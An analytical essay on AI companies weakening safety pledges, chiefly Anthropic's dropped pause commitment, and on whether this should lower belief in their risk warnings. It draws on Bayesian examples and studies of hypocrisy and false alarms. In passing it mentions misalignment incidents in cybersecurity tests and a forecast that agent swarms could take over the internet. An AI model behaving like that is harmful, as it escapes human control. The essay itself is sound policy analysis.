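Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, are more favourable, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They value the Risk Reports because no other leading company explains in a structured way why it goes ahead with its models, including those it uses only internally. But they point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges for itself whether it has met them. They think it could have made more promises that did not depend on anyone else, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. They also argue that if collective action is the problem, the company should push harder for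 regulation. They worry that other companies will copy the looser commitments without the added transparency.

Anthropic revised its commitment openly in February. It did not invoke its escape clause, and it wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, had not yet arisen. It also did not train a model that the old policy would clearly have forbidden, so it did not breach the commitment while it was in force. But people relied on what the company had told them, and its staff had described the promise as firmer than it turned out to be. How much that should count against Anthropic's warnings depends on whether those employees believed what they said, and the public evidence suggests that at least some did.

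### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's pledge of computing power for safety research is the best candidate for an outright breach. In July 2023 the company announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received close to the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power.

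If this is accurate, OpenAI neither kept its pledge nor announced that it was dropping it. The pledge left some room for argument because it set no timetable within the four years and covered only a share of the company's mid-2023 computing power, which became a small part of the total as the company grew. OpenAI could therefore devote that much to alignment research by 2027 without making the research a priority. But people who heard "20 percent" in 2023 would have taken it as a major sacrifice.

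In April 2025, OpenAI openly loosened its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, by adding a clause that allowed it to reduce its safeguards if another developer released a highly dangerous model without comparable ones. The clause resembles one that Anthropic had openly added six months earlier, but its conditions are stricter. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the rival had built or released such a model, whereas Anthropic could act when a rival was only about to do so. OpenAI would also have to announce the change, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

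Google DeepMind made its commitments conditional a year before Anthropic did. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, it said that if a model approached a dangerous level before the safeguards were ready, it would pause further development or release, or take extra precautions. In February 2025 it revised the framework to say that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. The change drew much less criticism than Anthropic's did, probably in part because Google DeepMind had never based its public case for trust mainly on a commitment to pause.

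Meta published its own framework in February 2025. The company promised to stop developing any model that posed a "critical" risk of catastrophe if Meta could not reduce that risk.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, published a comparison of nine companies. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or eliminated" promises to stop developing models that came close to a defined level of danger. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

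Seven outside reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They relied mostly on published policies, research and disclosures, and on a survey that five of the companies completed. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Anthropic's retreat had attracted the most criticism, but it could still rank first because the index measures far more than whether companies keep their promises, and a company that never promised to pause had no such promise to break.

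The institute has long called for tougher action on AI, and Axios notes that several of the reviewers share its concerns. This is some reason to be cautious about the grades, which depend on judgement, but it matters less for the finding about pauses, since anyone can compare the old and new texts. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that let customers inspect and adapt their models. A more serious limitation is that the headline finding groups very different changes together as "weakened or eliminated". OpenAI's 2025 clause left its safeguards in force until a rival did something dangerous, while Anthropic removed its general promise to pause.

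### Whether companies kept the promises they made to governments

Companies may also fail to keep commitments they haven't dropped. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by leading AI companies on matters such as testing, security and reporting, and more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on whether their public disclosures showed that they had kept these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights from theft, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

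A company that scored zero here may still have had excellent security for its weights and published nothing about it, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. The audit therefore found more promises that outsiders couldn't check than promises proven broken. That difference matters less than it seems to someone deciding how far to trust a company, because a company can't earn trust by keeping a promise that nobody can check.

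At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, went further by agreeing to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. This is in effect a commitment to pause, and the changes to the companies' own policies did not cancel it. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic wrote that the policy helped satisfy its White House and Seoul commitments. It left that sentence out of version 3.0, and its announcement of the change mentions neither set of commitments.

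The Seoul promise still stands on paper. It did not end in a breach or an open revision, and no company had to invoke an escape clause. But each company sets its own risk thresholds, so one that wants to keep developing a model can raise them and remain in compliance.

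## Whether dropping a safety pledge is a reason to doubt a later warning

These retreats have led some people to stop listening to the companies at all. About two weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown, rahulxyz (2026) pointed out in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* that the heads of the same laboratories had signed a statement on extinction risk in 2023 and had since "stepped on the gas". rahulxyz advises readers to ignore anything the laboratories say about the risks of AI. Kampmark (2026) raises the same doubt in *Counterfeit righteousness*, asking why the people building superintelligence developed it if they think it could extinguish humanity.

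Written out in steps, the doubter's argument goes like this:

1. Anyone who believes a danger is grave accepts large costs to avoid it.
2. The company refused such a cost when it dropped its pledge.
3. So the company does not believe its own warning.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. Neither is quite true as it stands.

### Whether the company refused a cost

Anthropic dropped a promise to pause, which is different from refusing to pause. By its own account, none of its models had yet reached the point where the promise would have stopped it, and it maintained the safeguards it already had. But it refused to bind itself in advance because it foresaw a pause that might have lasted years.

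In November 2026, Amodei offered a conditional commitment in the pledge's place. He called a pause infeasible and undesirable, but added that Anthropic "would stop" if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes the sentence and disagrees with most of it. Only Anthropic can know whether it still believes this, so if it never stops, outsiders won't be able to tell whether it stayed confident or never meant to stop.

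The second premise therefore holds only in a weaker form, which is that the company declined to commit itself to a large future sacrifice. A doubter can still use this weaker premise, provided that a sincere company would have made and kept the commitment.

### Why a sincere company might carry on

A person can believe in a danger and still refuse to pay for a precaution that doesn't work. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe if the company carries on and p′ the probability if it stops. Let D be the harm the catastrophe would do and C the cost of stopping. A company that cares about the harm has reason to stop alone only if

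(p − p′)D > C

Calling a danger grave means that pD is large. The decision to stop depends on p − p′, the difference that stopping would make, which can be close to zero even when pD is large. A trawler owner may be certain that the cod are about to collapse and still go fishing, because other boats will catch whatever he leaves. His decision to fish doesn't show that he thinks the stock is healthy.

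This is the collective-action problem, the main objection to the doubter's first premise, but the objection needs more support for AI than for cod. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk of human extinction is 10 percent if a company carries on and 9.9 percent if it stops. Among eight billion people, that difference of a tenth of a percentage point comes to eight million expected deaths. Someone who sincerely believed those figures would have trouble naming a commercial loss that outweighed those deaths. When the stakes are this high, a company has to argue that stopping would not help at all or would make things worse, not just that it would help only a little.

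In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others raced on, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. In remarks that Mowshowitz reproduces, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, added that the company would probably "lose relevance as an innovator" if it stopped in a situation where its own work added no risk.

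Some support for this comes from outside Anthropic's management. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by employees of rival laboratories, describes every company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories know their own firms, though many of them share their employers' interest in continuing development. They also say only that the pressure exists, and a company could be under great pressure not to slow down alone even if doing so would help.

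Anthropic's position in the race makes its argument harder to accept. A laboratory in third place can say that the frontier will move at the same speed without it, but the leading laboratory sets much of that speed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is currently winning, and was preparing to go public while telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Version 3.0 partly accounts for this difference, since it still promises a delay when Anthropic has a clear lead.

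A pause might also change what others do. Williams and Freund think one would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have spurred governments to deal with the collective-action problem. Lifland wants American developers to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Karnofsky, however, thought that a company pausing alone in the current political climate would look deluded, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also argued that the leader in a race can propose a draw most believably, because nobody can suspect it of trying to avoid losing. By that reasoning, rivals have reason to take Amodei's proposal seriously because it comes from the leader, although that lead makes Karpf suspicious.

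No leading laboratory has tried a long unilateral pause, so there is no direct evidence to settle the disagreement. But the first premise fails even if Anthropic is wrong, as long as an intelligent person who feared AI could believe that stopping alone would be useless. Plenty of people who fear AI and don't work for Anthropic do believe this. Mowshowitz quotes one of them, the researcher known as davidad, who once thought voluntary slowdowns were a nice idea but by 2026 had come to think that racing gave most people now alive their best chance.

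### How far belief should fall

A company that thought the danger was nonsense and made its pledge for publicity would also blame its competitors when the pledge became inconvenient. Mowshowitz worries that "you should see the other guy" will serve as an excuse for going ahead with almost anything, however risky. So the excuse by itself is no evidence of sincerity. How much a dropped pledge counts against a later warning depends on how much more often insincere companies drop their pledges than sincere ones do.

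Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, turns this into a calculation. Call a company sincere if it believes in the danger it warns about. Let s be an observer's belief that the company is sincere before it drops the pledge, a the probability that a sincere company would drop it, and b the probability that an insincere one would. Afterwards, the observer should believe

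P(sincere) = sa / (sa + (1 − s)b)

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that s, an observer's initial belief that a company is sincere, is 60 percent, and that an insincere company has a 90 percent chance of dropping its pledge. An observer who takes the collective-action problem seriously might give a sincere company a 70 percent chance of dropping it. Out of 100 such companies, 42 of the 60 sincere ones and 36 of the 40 insincere ones would drop the pledge. So 42 of the 78 companies that drop it are sincere, and the observer's belief that a company is sincere falls from 60 percent to about 54 percent once it drops its pledge.

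Another observer thinks a sincere company would almost never break such a promise, and puts the probability at 0.1. In that case only 6 of the 60 sincere companies drop the pledge, along with the same 36 insincere ones. The observer's belief that a company is sincere, given that it dropped the pledge, falls to 6 in 42, or about 14 percent.

These two observers began with the same opinion of the company and saw it do the same thing. Both reasoned correctly, yet they end up 40 points apart because they disagree about what a sincere company would do. Much of the dispute over Anthropic's decision in February is of this kind. Someone who believed what employees told Habryka about the policy would choose a figure near 0.1, while Williams and Freund, who never expected a pause, would choose 0.7 or higher.

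The forgiving observer would also have learned much more if the company had kept its pledge. Only 18 of the 60 sincere companies and 4 of the 40 insincere ones keep theirs, so the observer's belief that the company is sincere would have risen to 82 percent. That is a gain of 22 points, compared with the 6 points the company loses by dropping the pledge. A good excuse protects a company from suspicion but gives no one a reason to trust it more. Similarly, in Sobel's model, good conduct is evidence of honesty only if a liar would have behaved differently.

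Some harsh verdicts on the industry weaken this inference less than they seem to. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for many years, as saying that, so far as he can recall, AI companies that promise to do something safe and expensive later always renege "as soon as the bill comes due". (He allows one exception, Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind to sell it to Google with a promised ethics board.) If every company reneges, a and b are both close to 1, and reneging can't help anyone tell sincere companies from insincere ones. The pattern is still a strong reason to expect little from the next promise. It might also mean that no AI company is sincere, but anyone who believes that should have started below 60 percent.

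The starting figure matters as much as the other two, and some evidence about it predates the pledge. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points to a record of an October 2013 discussion, before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed, in which Amodei talked about the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, Amodei told a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies let safety slide, and that he hoped to make them cooperate. Claude did not yet exist, so he can hardly have invented the danger to sell it.

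The old interviews are strong evidence of what Amodei believed in 2017, which makes Anthropic's fear more believable. They are weaker evidence of how carefully he chooses his words in 2026, when he has a company to run. They also make Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause look more careless. If its chief executive understood the race between companies in 2017, the company had every reason to foresee that its rivals might not stop when it did.

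An observer can also ask what else a sincere company would do if competition had trapped it. I.M.J. McInnis, a reader quoted by Mowshowitz, complained that such a company should be "screaming from the rooftops" that incentives were forcing it to give up things that mattered for human survival. Williams and Freund made a milder version of this complaint when they called for Anthropic to push harder for regulation. By that standard, Amodei's essay in September counts in his favour. Suppose a sincere company in this position would publicly call for an industry-wide slowdown with probability 0.6, and an insincere one with probability 0.3. Such a call would raise the forgiving observer's belief in the company's sincerity from 54 to 70 percent, and the stern observer's from 14 to 25 percent.

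The figure of 0.3 may be too low for a company in the lead. A slowdown that kept companies in their current order would benefit the leader whether or not it believed in the danger. If insincere leaders would call for one as often as sincere leaders, the essay shouldn't change anyone's mind. Its value as evidence depends largely on whether the terms would hurt the company proposing them.

Dividing companies into sincere and insincere also leaves out people who believe in the danger and have talked themselves into thinking that they must be the ones to face it, which may be the most common case. The journalist Garrison Lovely, also quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks that people who believe their presence improves the race will never be able to leave it. Such people are honest when they warn, but their business depends on the more doubtful judgement that the technology is safer in their hands than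 in anyone else's. An observer who suspects this should discount the company's reassurances about itself much more heavily than its account of the danger.

### What a pledge does to warnings and to silence

Besides being a clue to what the company believes, the pledge made the company's warnings more credible. While it was in force, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could oblige the company to build costly security or stop training. The company would not have declared this lightly, so people had reason to believe it if it did. Without the pledge, the same announcement commits the company to much less, so the company can make it on weaker grounds.

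Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an observer thinks a new model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. While the pledge is in force, the company declares the model dangerous with probability 0.5 if it is and 0.05 if it isn't. After the company drops the pledge, those probabilities rise to 0.9 and 0.45.

| | Pledge in force | Pledge dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a declaration if the danger is real | 50% | 90% |
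| Chance of a declaration if it is not | 5% | 45% |
| Belief in danger after a declaration | 71% | 33% |
| Belief in danger after silence | 12% | 4% |

A declaration provides less than half as much evidence without the pledge, but silence becomes more reassuring. A company bound by the pledge might have said nothing to avoid the consequences of speaking. Once the pledge is dropped, the company has less to fear from speaking, so its silence more often means that it found nothing.

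Out of 1,000 such models, 200 are dangerous. With the pledge, the company keeps quiet about 100 of them and raises 40 false alarms. Without it, the company keeps quiet about 20 but raises 360 false alarms. An audience that acts on every declaration, and on nothing else, does better without the pledge only if it considers a missed danger more than four times as bad as a false alarm. That seems a modest requirement for a catastrophe, as long as the audience keeps acting after several hundred false alarms.

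The half of the real dangers that goes undeclared corresponds to a complaint about the old policy. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that the policy gave it an incentive not to declare that its models had reached the higher thresholds, which could mislead people about the risk. Mowshowitz dislikes the new policy but agrees that its Risk Reports are more likely to be honest and complete, because nothing in them can block a release. He also quotes a harsher criticism from a LessWrong commenter, aysja, who argues that if a company can't trust itself to measure the capabilities that would make it pause, its attempt to govern itself has failed.

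Anthropic had room to shade its findings. When it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the junior-researcher threshold, most of the relevant tests were already too easy for the model. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees. Anthropic itself called such assessments more subjective than it would like. Much could therefore depend on the opinions of a few people whose employer would have faced extra obligations if they had answered differently, though nothing here shows that they answered dishonestly.

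Since dropping the pledge, Anthropic has raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models. The document released with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 changed the estimate from "very low" to "low", and Anthropic explained that incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. One would expect such a change if the new policy had made it easier for Anthropic to be candid. But the company might have said the same under the old policy, and "low" is still a reassuring word. The explanation is more useful than the label because outsiders can examine the incidents.

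How much credibility a declaration has lost depends on whether people thought the pledge would hold. Observers like Williams and Freund, who doubted it, should see a smaller difference between the two columns of the table, because they had less reason to think a declaration under the old policy would have serious consequences for the company. People inside the company apparently did take those consequences seriously, since Karnofsky says that they distorted people's judgement.

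Dropping a pledge doesn't automatically make silence more informative either. Commercial pressure gives a company reasons to keep quiet even when it has promised nothing, particularly before a sale of shares. If, after dropping the pledge, the company had only a 0.6 probability of declaring a real danger and still had a 0.45 probability of declaring a false one, belief in the danger would be 15 percent after silence and only 25 percent after a declaration. Silence would then be less informative than it was under the pledge. It becomes more informative only if the company becomes much more willing to report real dangers, not just more willing to issue warnings in general.

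Mowshowitz has adapted to the change. In his review of the company's August report, *Anthropic Risk Report*, he says he takes such documents "seriously" but no longer "literally". He would expect a laboratory to change a threshold if a model crossed it on paper but seemed harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it had not. A reader who thinks this way can still learn what the company's staff believe, but has to infer it from the report's evidence and tone, because the written threshold may not determine the formal finding.

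The loss is greatest for formal findings, because those findings triggered the pledge. An essay by the chief executive never obliged Anthropic to do anything, so Amodei could have published his September warning a year earlier without stopping any training runs. But he would have faced an awkward question about why the company's models had not crossed its own thresholds if they were so close to being able to take over the internet. That question is easier to answer now that the pledge is gone.

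Williams and Freund also point out that a report admitting to unacceptable risk while justifying the model's release would cause less of a stir than a pause would have. The table partly supports this, since a declaration that requires little sacrifice moves belief by 13 points and one that requires a large sacrifice moves it by 51. But a pause would also stop the company's own contribution to the danger for as long as it lasted.

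### Doubting the company and doubting the danger

Even if the doubter's argument succeeds, it shows only what the company believes. Kampmark's question and rahulxyz's advice are both about the speaker, and concluding that AI is less dangerous than the speaker says requires a further argument. If a company's warning provides no evidence, an observer should return to whatever she believed before hearing it.

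An example shows how little this step matters. Suppose an observer thinks, on other evidence, that there is a 20 percent chance of some AI danger. Suppose also that a sincere company warns with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.1 if it isn't, while an insincere company always warns. If she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the company is sincere, its warning raises her estimate of the danger to 34 percent. If she uses the forgiving observer's figure after the pledge was dropped, 54 percent, the warning raises her estimate to 31 percent. If she uses the stern observer's 14 percent, the warning raises it to 22 percent. The broken pledge can remove nearly all of the warning's effect, but it can't lower her estimate below the original 20 percent, because that estimate didn't depend on the company.

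Alexander collects other evidence on whether that starting point should be high or low. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, mostly academics with no company ties. Over half put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or similarly permanent disempowerment, at 10 percent or more, and 72 percent wanted safety research to get higher priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the Turing Award for deep learning, have campaigned about the danger since 2023, and Hinton left Google to do so. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried, which fits poorly with the theory that company heads talk up the danger for profit.

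Alexander also lists people who gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. Anthropic's decision in February is no reason to trust any of these people less. They may still be wrong, since experts can share a mistake and a survey of researchers' guesses does not measure the risk.

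Their evidence supports the general view that advanced AI might be catastrophic, so on that question an observer loses little by ignoring Anthropic altogether. It gives much less support to Amodei's claim that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, which rests partly on what he has seen inside his own company. Most academics have not seen its unreleased models or internal logs. The more a warning depends on private knowledge, the more credibility it loses when people stop trusting the person giving it, and the most urgent warnings from AI companies tend to depend on such knowledge.

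Distrust of the company can even be a reason to do more about the danger. Karpf grants for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine, but still objects to letting the industry police itself. He wants people to take Amodei's writing just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power. Someone who believes the warning might settle for a voluntary slowdown if they trusted the company completely, but after watching it drop its pledge, they have good reason to want somebody else to write and enforce the rules.

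## Studies of how people respond to false alarms and inconsistent advisers

The observers in these calculations revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, but real people may be harsher or more forgiving. No published experiment seems to have told some people that an AI company dropped a safety pledge and others that it kept one, then asked both groups how much they believe the company's warning. The nearest evidence comes from studies of how people respond to climate researchers who waste energy, solar-power campaigners who don't have solar panels, and tornado warnings that turn out to be false alarms.

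### Advisers who ignore their own advice

Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, recruited 3,646 Americans online and had them read about a talk by a leading climate researcher. He tells his audience to fly less and use less energy at home, and he recommends one of six public policies, such as a carbon tax. Then someone asks about his own home. In one version he has a modest house, a low energy bill and efficient appliances. In the other he has a large house and a high bill, and hasn't bought efficient appliances.

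On a credibility scale from −1 to +1, the researcher with the modest house averaged 0.51 and the one with the large house 0.07. The same team found a similar gap in 2016, with averages of 0.55 and 0.00. Respondents' general politics made little difference after the team controlled for their views on climate change.

Part of this drop is built into the scale, because two of its six statements are that the researcher's behaviour matches his advice and that he has good reasons for it. Someone could disagree with both and still trust his science. Support for his policies is less affected by this problem, and it fell much less. For most of the policies the difference was about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and for renewable energy it was too small to distinguish from zero. The large house lowered the researcher's credibility by 22 percent of the length of the scale, but lowered support for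 his policies by only about 5 percent.

Respondents also said whether they thought climate change was happening. Attari and colleagues used those answers to help explain respondents' opinions of the researcher, but did not test whether the size of his house had changed the answers. Their results are therefore about advice, and do not show whether a hypocrite's audience also becomes less convinced of the danger.

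Inconsistency also seems to matter when people are spending their own money. From 2012 to 2015, a campaign in 56 Connecticut towns offered households a group discount on solar panels, and a volunteer "ambassador" in each town encouraged neighbours to join. About two thirds of the ambassadors did not install panels through the programme themselves. In *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods*, Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues found about 19 more installations (95 percent confidence interval 4 to 34) in towns where the ambassador had installed panels through the programme.

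Keen ambassadors might both buy panels and work harder, so the researchers also estimated the effect using only differences in how much sun the ambassadors' roofs got. An ambassador whose roof gets too little sun can't install panels, however keen he is. This estimate was 27 extra installations, with an interval from 10 to 45.

Ambassadors whose roofs were too shaded for solar panels had a perfect excuse for not installing them, but they still recruited fewer neighbours than ambassadors with panels. An AI company that blames its competitors for a dropped pledge might likewise persuade fewer people, even if its excuse is sound. However, the neighbours may not have known about the shade, and an ambassador without panels also can't tell anyone what having them installed was like.

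### What people infer about the speaker

Kraft-Todd and colleagues explain the result with the theory that actions can reveal whether people believe what they say. Someone who says that a wild mushroom is safe may not mean it, but eating one shows that he does, because a person who thought it poisonous would expect it to harm him. On this theory, the ambassador's panels matter because they show that he thinks panels are worthwhile.

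Their experiments tested this directly. In the simplest, 200 people read an appeal from an ambassador and rated how likely they would be to install panels, on a scale from 1 to 7. Their ratings averaged 5.06 if he had installed panels and 3.97 if he had not, a gap of 0.75 standard deviations, which is large for a study of this kind. With 1,206 people and four less familiar causes, such as replacing grass lawns and buying only second-hand goods, the gap was smaller, at 0.33 standard deviations.

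In another experiment, 399 people read the same appeal and also learned the ambassador's private opinion, which they had supposedly overheard him share in confidence. The effect of his having panels himself fell to 0.25 standard deviations, while the effect of his private opinion was 1.86. An ambassador who believed in solar power but had no panels got an average rating of 4.89, while one who had panels but privately thought they were a waste got 2.46. People will apparently follow advice from someone who doesn't follow it himself if they are confident that he believes it.

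For AI companies, this makes evidence of private belief more valuable than a consistent record. Amodei's 2013 remarks about superintelligence are such evidence, and internal messages about a model's dangers would be too. Neither is as good as an overheard private remark that experimenters guarantee is genuine. The comparison with refusing a poisonous mushroom is also imperfect, because the person who refuses it saves himself, while a company that stops building AI is still exposed to its competitors' models.

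People dislike hypocrites, which is different from disbelieving them. Jordan, Sommers, Bloom and colleagues (2017) argue in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* that people dislike hypocrites for being deceptive. Condemning bad behaviour suggests that the speaker behaves well, so a hypocrite gets praise he hasn't earned. The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes their online study, in which 619 people read about characters in four situations, including an athlete who takes drugs and a student who cheats on an exam. Participants thought better of a character who condemned the misconduct, but only if they knew nothing about how that character behaved.

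Condemning bad behavior improved a character's image more than a plain statement that he behaved well. But people thought less of someone who illegally downloaded music while condemning the practice than of someone who did it and falsely denied it.

This fits Habryka and Mowshowitz's complaint that Anthropic benefited from its pause commitment and then dropped it. If the theory of false signals is right, resentment should be strongest among people who gave the company credit for the promise, and weak among those who, like Williams and Freund, never expected a pause.

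### Admitting the inconsistency, or ending it

If people dislike hypocrites for deceiving others, they should forgive those who admit their failings. Jordan and colleagues tested this by describing characters who condemned a form of misconduct but said that they sometimes committed it themselves. Respondents judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing and kept quiet about it. Confessing to a different but equally serious offence did not help, because it did not correct the false impression that the characters avoided the misconduct they condemned.

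An AI company that says "this technology is dangerous and we are building it" resembles one of these honest hypocrites, as does one that announces it is dropping a commitment. But the characters in the study admitted their failings before anyone had relied on them, whereas Anthropic had already benefited from its promise for more than two years. The respondents were also judging character, and were not asked whether downloading music was as harmful as the hypocrite had said.

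A company could avoid the problem by promising less to begin with, but modest promises can hurt its reputation. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (2023) reports that people who take flexible, realistic moral positions face social penalties, and that communicators, including US government officials, expect those penalties. If the same is true of safety policies, companies have a reason to sound firmer than they are. A company that states its escape clause prominently would look less principled than one that puts it in a footnote, at least until the second company uses the clause.

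Changing one's behaviour may restore credibility better than explaining it. In March 2016, Attari and colleagues had 1,772 people read about a climate researcher who either still used a lot of energy or had reformed to some degree. In one version, he used to fly all over the world to give talks but now flew only twice a year. Even this partial reform raised his credibility to about the level of a researcher who had always had a small carbon footprint. The team concluded that people judged him by his present behaviour rather than his past.

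That sounds like Press's view of governments, but the study showed it only for a change in the reassuring direction. No participant read about a researcher who gave up flying, took credit for it and then started again, which would be closer to what Anthropic did. The team also took its comparison figures from its earlier survey and does not know how long the effects last. At most, the result suggests that a company that restored a dropped safeguard could regain trust fairly quickly.

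### Warnings that come to nothing

A company can also lose credibility by being wrong, and research on weather warnings shows how people react. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. Forecasters have long worried that false alarms will make people ignore later warnings.

The most serious evidence for this "cry wolf" effect comes from tornado casualties. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates. An increase of one standard deviation in the rate was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries, after adjusting for factors such as tornado strength. However, they inferred from the casualties that people had failed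 to take shelter and did not observe this directly.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned households after 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010, usually within a few weeks, and asked people what they had done. They completed 804 interviews. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves. They estimated that if a county's false-alarm rate was ten percentage points higher, the odds of someone there taking any protective action were about 18 percent lower.

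Yet the respondents had little idea how common false alarms were. Asked to rate their frequency from 1 to 10, about 65 percent answered 1 or 2, although in most of the areas more than half the warnings were false. Their impressions neither matched the real rate in their county nor predicted what they did. False alarms may change people's habits without their noticing, or a county's false-alarm rate may be a proxy for something else, such as how often its storms are weak. Trainor and colleagues urge caution, and only 11 percent of the households they tried to reach gave an interview.

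In a later, larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in twelve southeastern states in the summer of 2016. A county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people said they had acted on a warning. Those who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had. Respondents guessed that 39 percent of warnings in their area were false, but the average in their counties was close to 90 percent.

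The difference between the two studies is too large to be explained by chance alone. One likely reason is that Trainor and colleagues asked about a specific warning from a few weeks earlier, while the southeastern survey asked people to remember further back. Another is that false-alarm rates were high almost everywhere in the Southeast. About 30 percent of respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been false, which leaves few counties with accurate warnings for comparison. The Southeast also gets many brief, weak tornadoes, so its residents may have come to expect warnings that lead to nothing.

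People give mixed accounts of how they react to false alarms. Of the southeastern respondents, 58 percent said that after a false alarm they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, but 38 percent said they would second-guess it. They mainly felt relief and gratitude, and their anger hardly changed. Lim and colleagues also cite research by Ripberger and others, which found that both missed tornadoes and false alarms reduced trust in the National Weather Service. So a forecaster can't protect its reputation simply by warning less, and neither can an AI company if something does go wrong.

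These findings suggest that warners fear the cry-wolf effect more than they need to, but false alarms are less likely to damage trust in tornado warnings than in warnings about AI. A false tornado alarm sends a family to the basement for a few minutes, while a mistaken call to slow down AI could set companies and countries back by years. People have also seen pictures of the damage from real tornadoes, so they know the next warning might be right. And the Weather Service has no products to sell and has not abandoned a safety pledge.

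The last difference may matter most, because people don't treat all false alarms alike. When Trainor and colleagues asked respondents what a false alarm was, 41 percent described a reasonable prediction that did not come true. In contrast, 35 percent described a warning that nobody should have given, and a few of them said that forecasters had lied. If Amodei's forecast about the internet does not come true, a person who already distrusts Anthropic will probably see it as a warning that nobody should have given.

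### Speakers with something to gain

Listeners notice whether a speaker would gain or lose by being believed. In a 1966 experiment, the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had students read either a prosecutor's or a convicted criminal's views on how much power the courts should have. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for weaker courts, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones, against his own interest.

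Under Morris's model, people should respond in roughly this way to advice that runs against the adviser's suspected bias. But the experiment made the criminal's interest obvious, whereas people disagree about whether an AI company gains or loses by calling its own product dangerous.

People also correct for bias less than they should. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed this in 2005 with jars of coins. Some participants saw a jar briefly from a distance and guessed how much money it held, with help from an adviser who had studied it up close. When the researchers paid advisers more when the guesses were higher, the advisers exaggerated. When the advisers also had to disclose how they were paid, they exaggerated even more, and the guessers did not lower their guesses enough to make up for it. A chief executive who admits to a conflict of interest may therefore mislead his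 audience more, if the admission makes him feel free to overstate his case.

Most surveys about AI don measure something other than whether people find companies' warnings credible. In a 2025 poll by Gallup and Bentley University, for example, 31 percent of Americans said they trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, which is an opinion about how companies behave. To measure a warning's credibility, researchers would have to ask people separately whether the company believes what it says and whether the danger is real.

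### From survey respondents to officials

Most of these participants were members of the American public, and many came from one online labour market. The climate study's respondents had a median age of 34, were better educated than the country as a whole, and included nearly three times as many liberals as conservatives. They spent a few minutes judging an imaginary person and had nothing to lose by misjudging him. Officials deciding whether to regulate an industry have more information and time, and they can ask companies for their test results.

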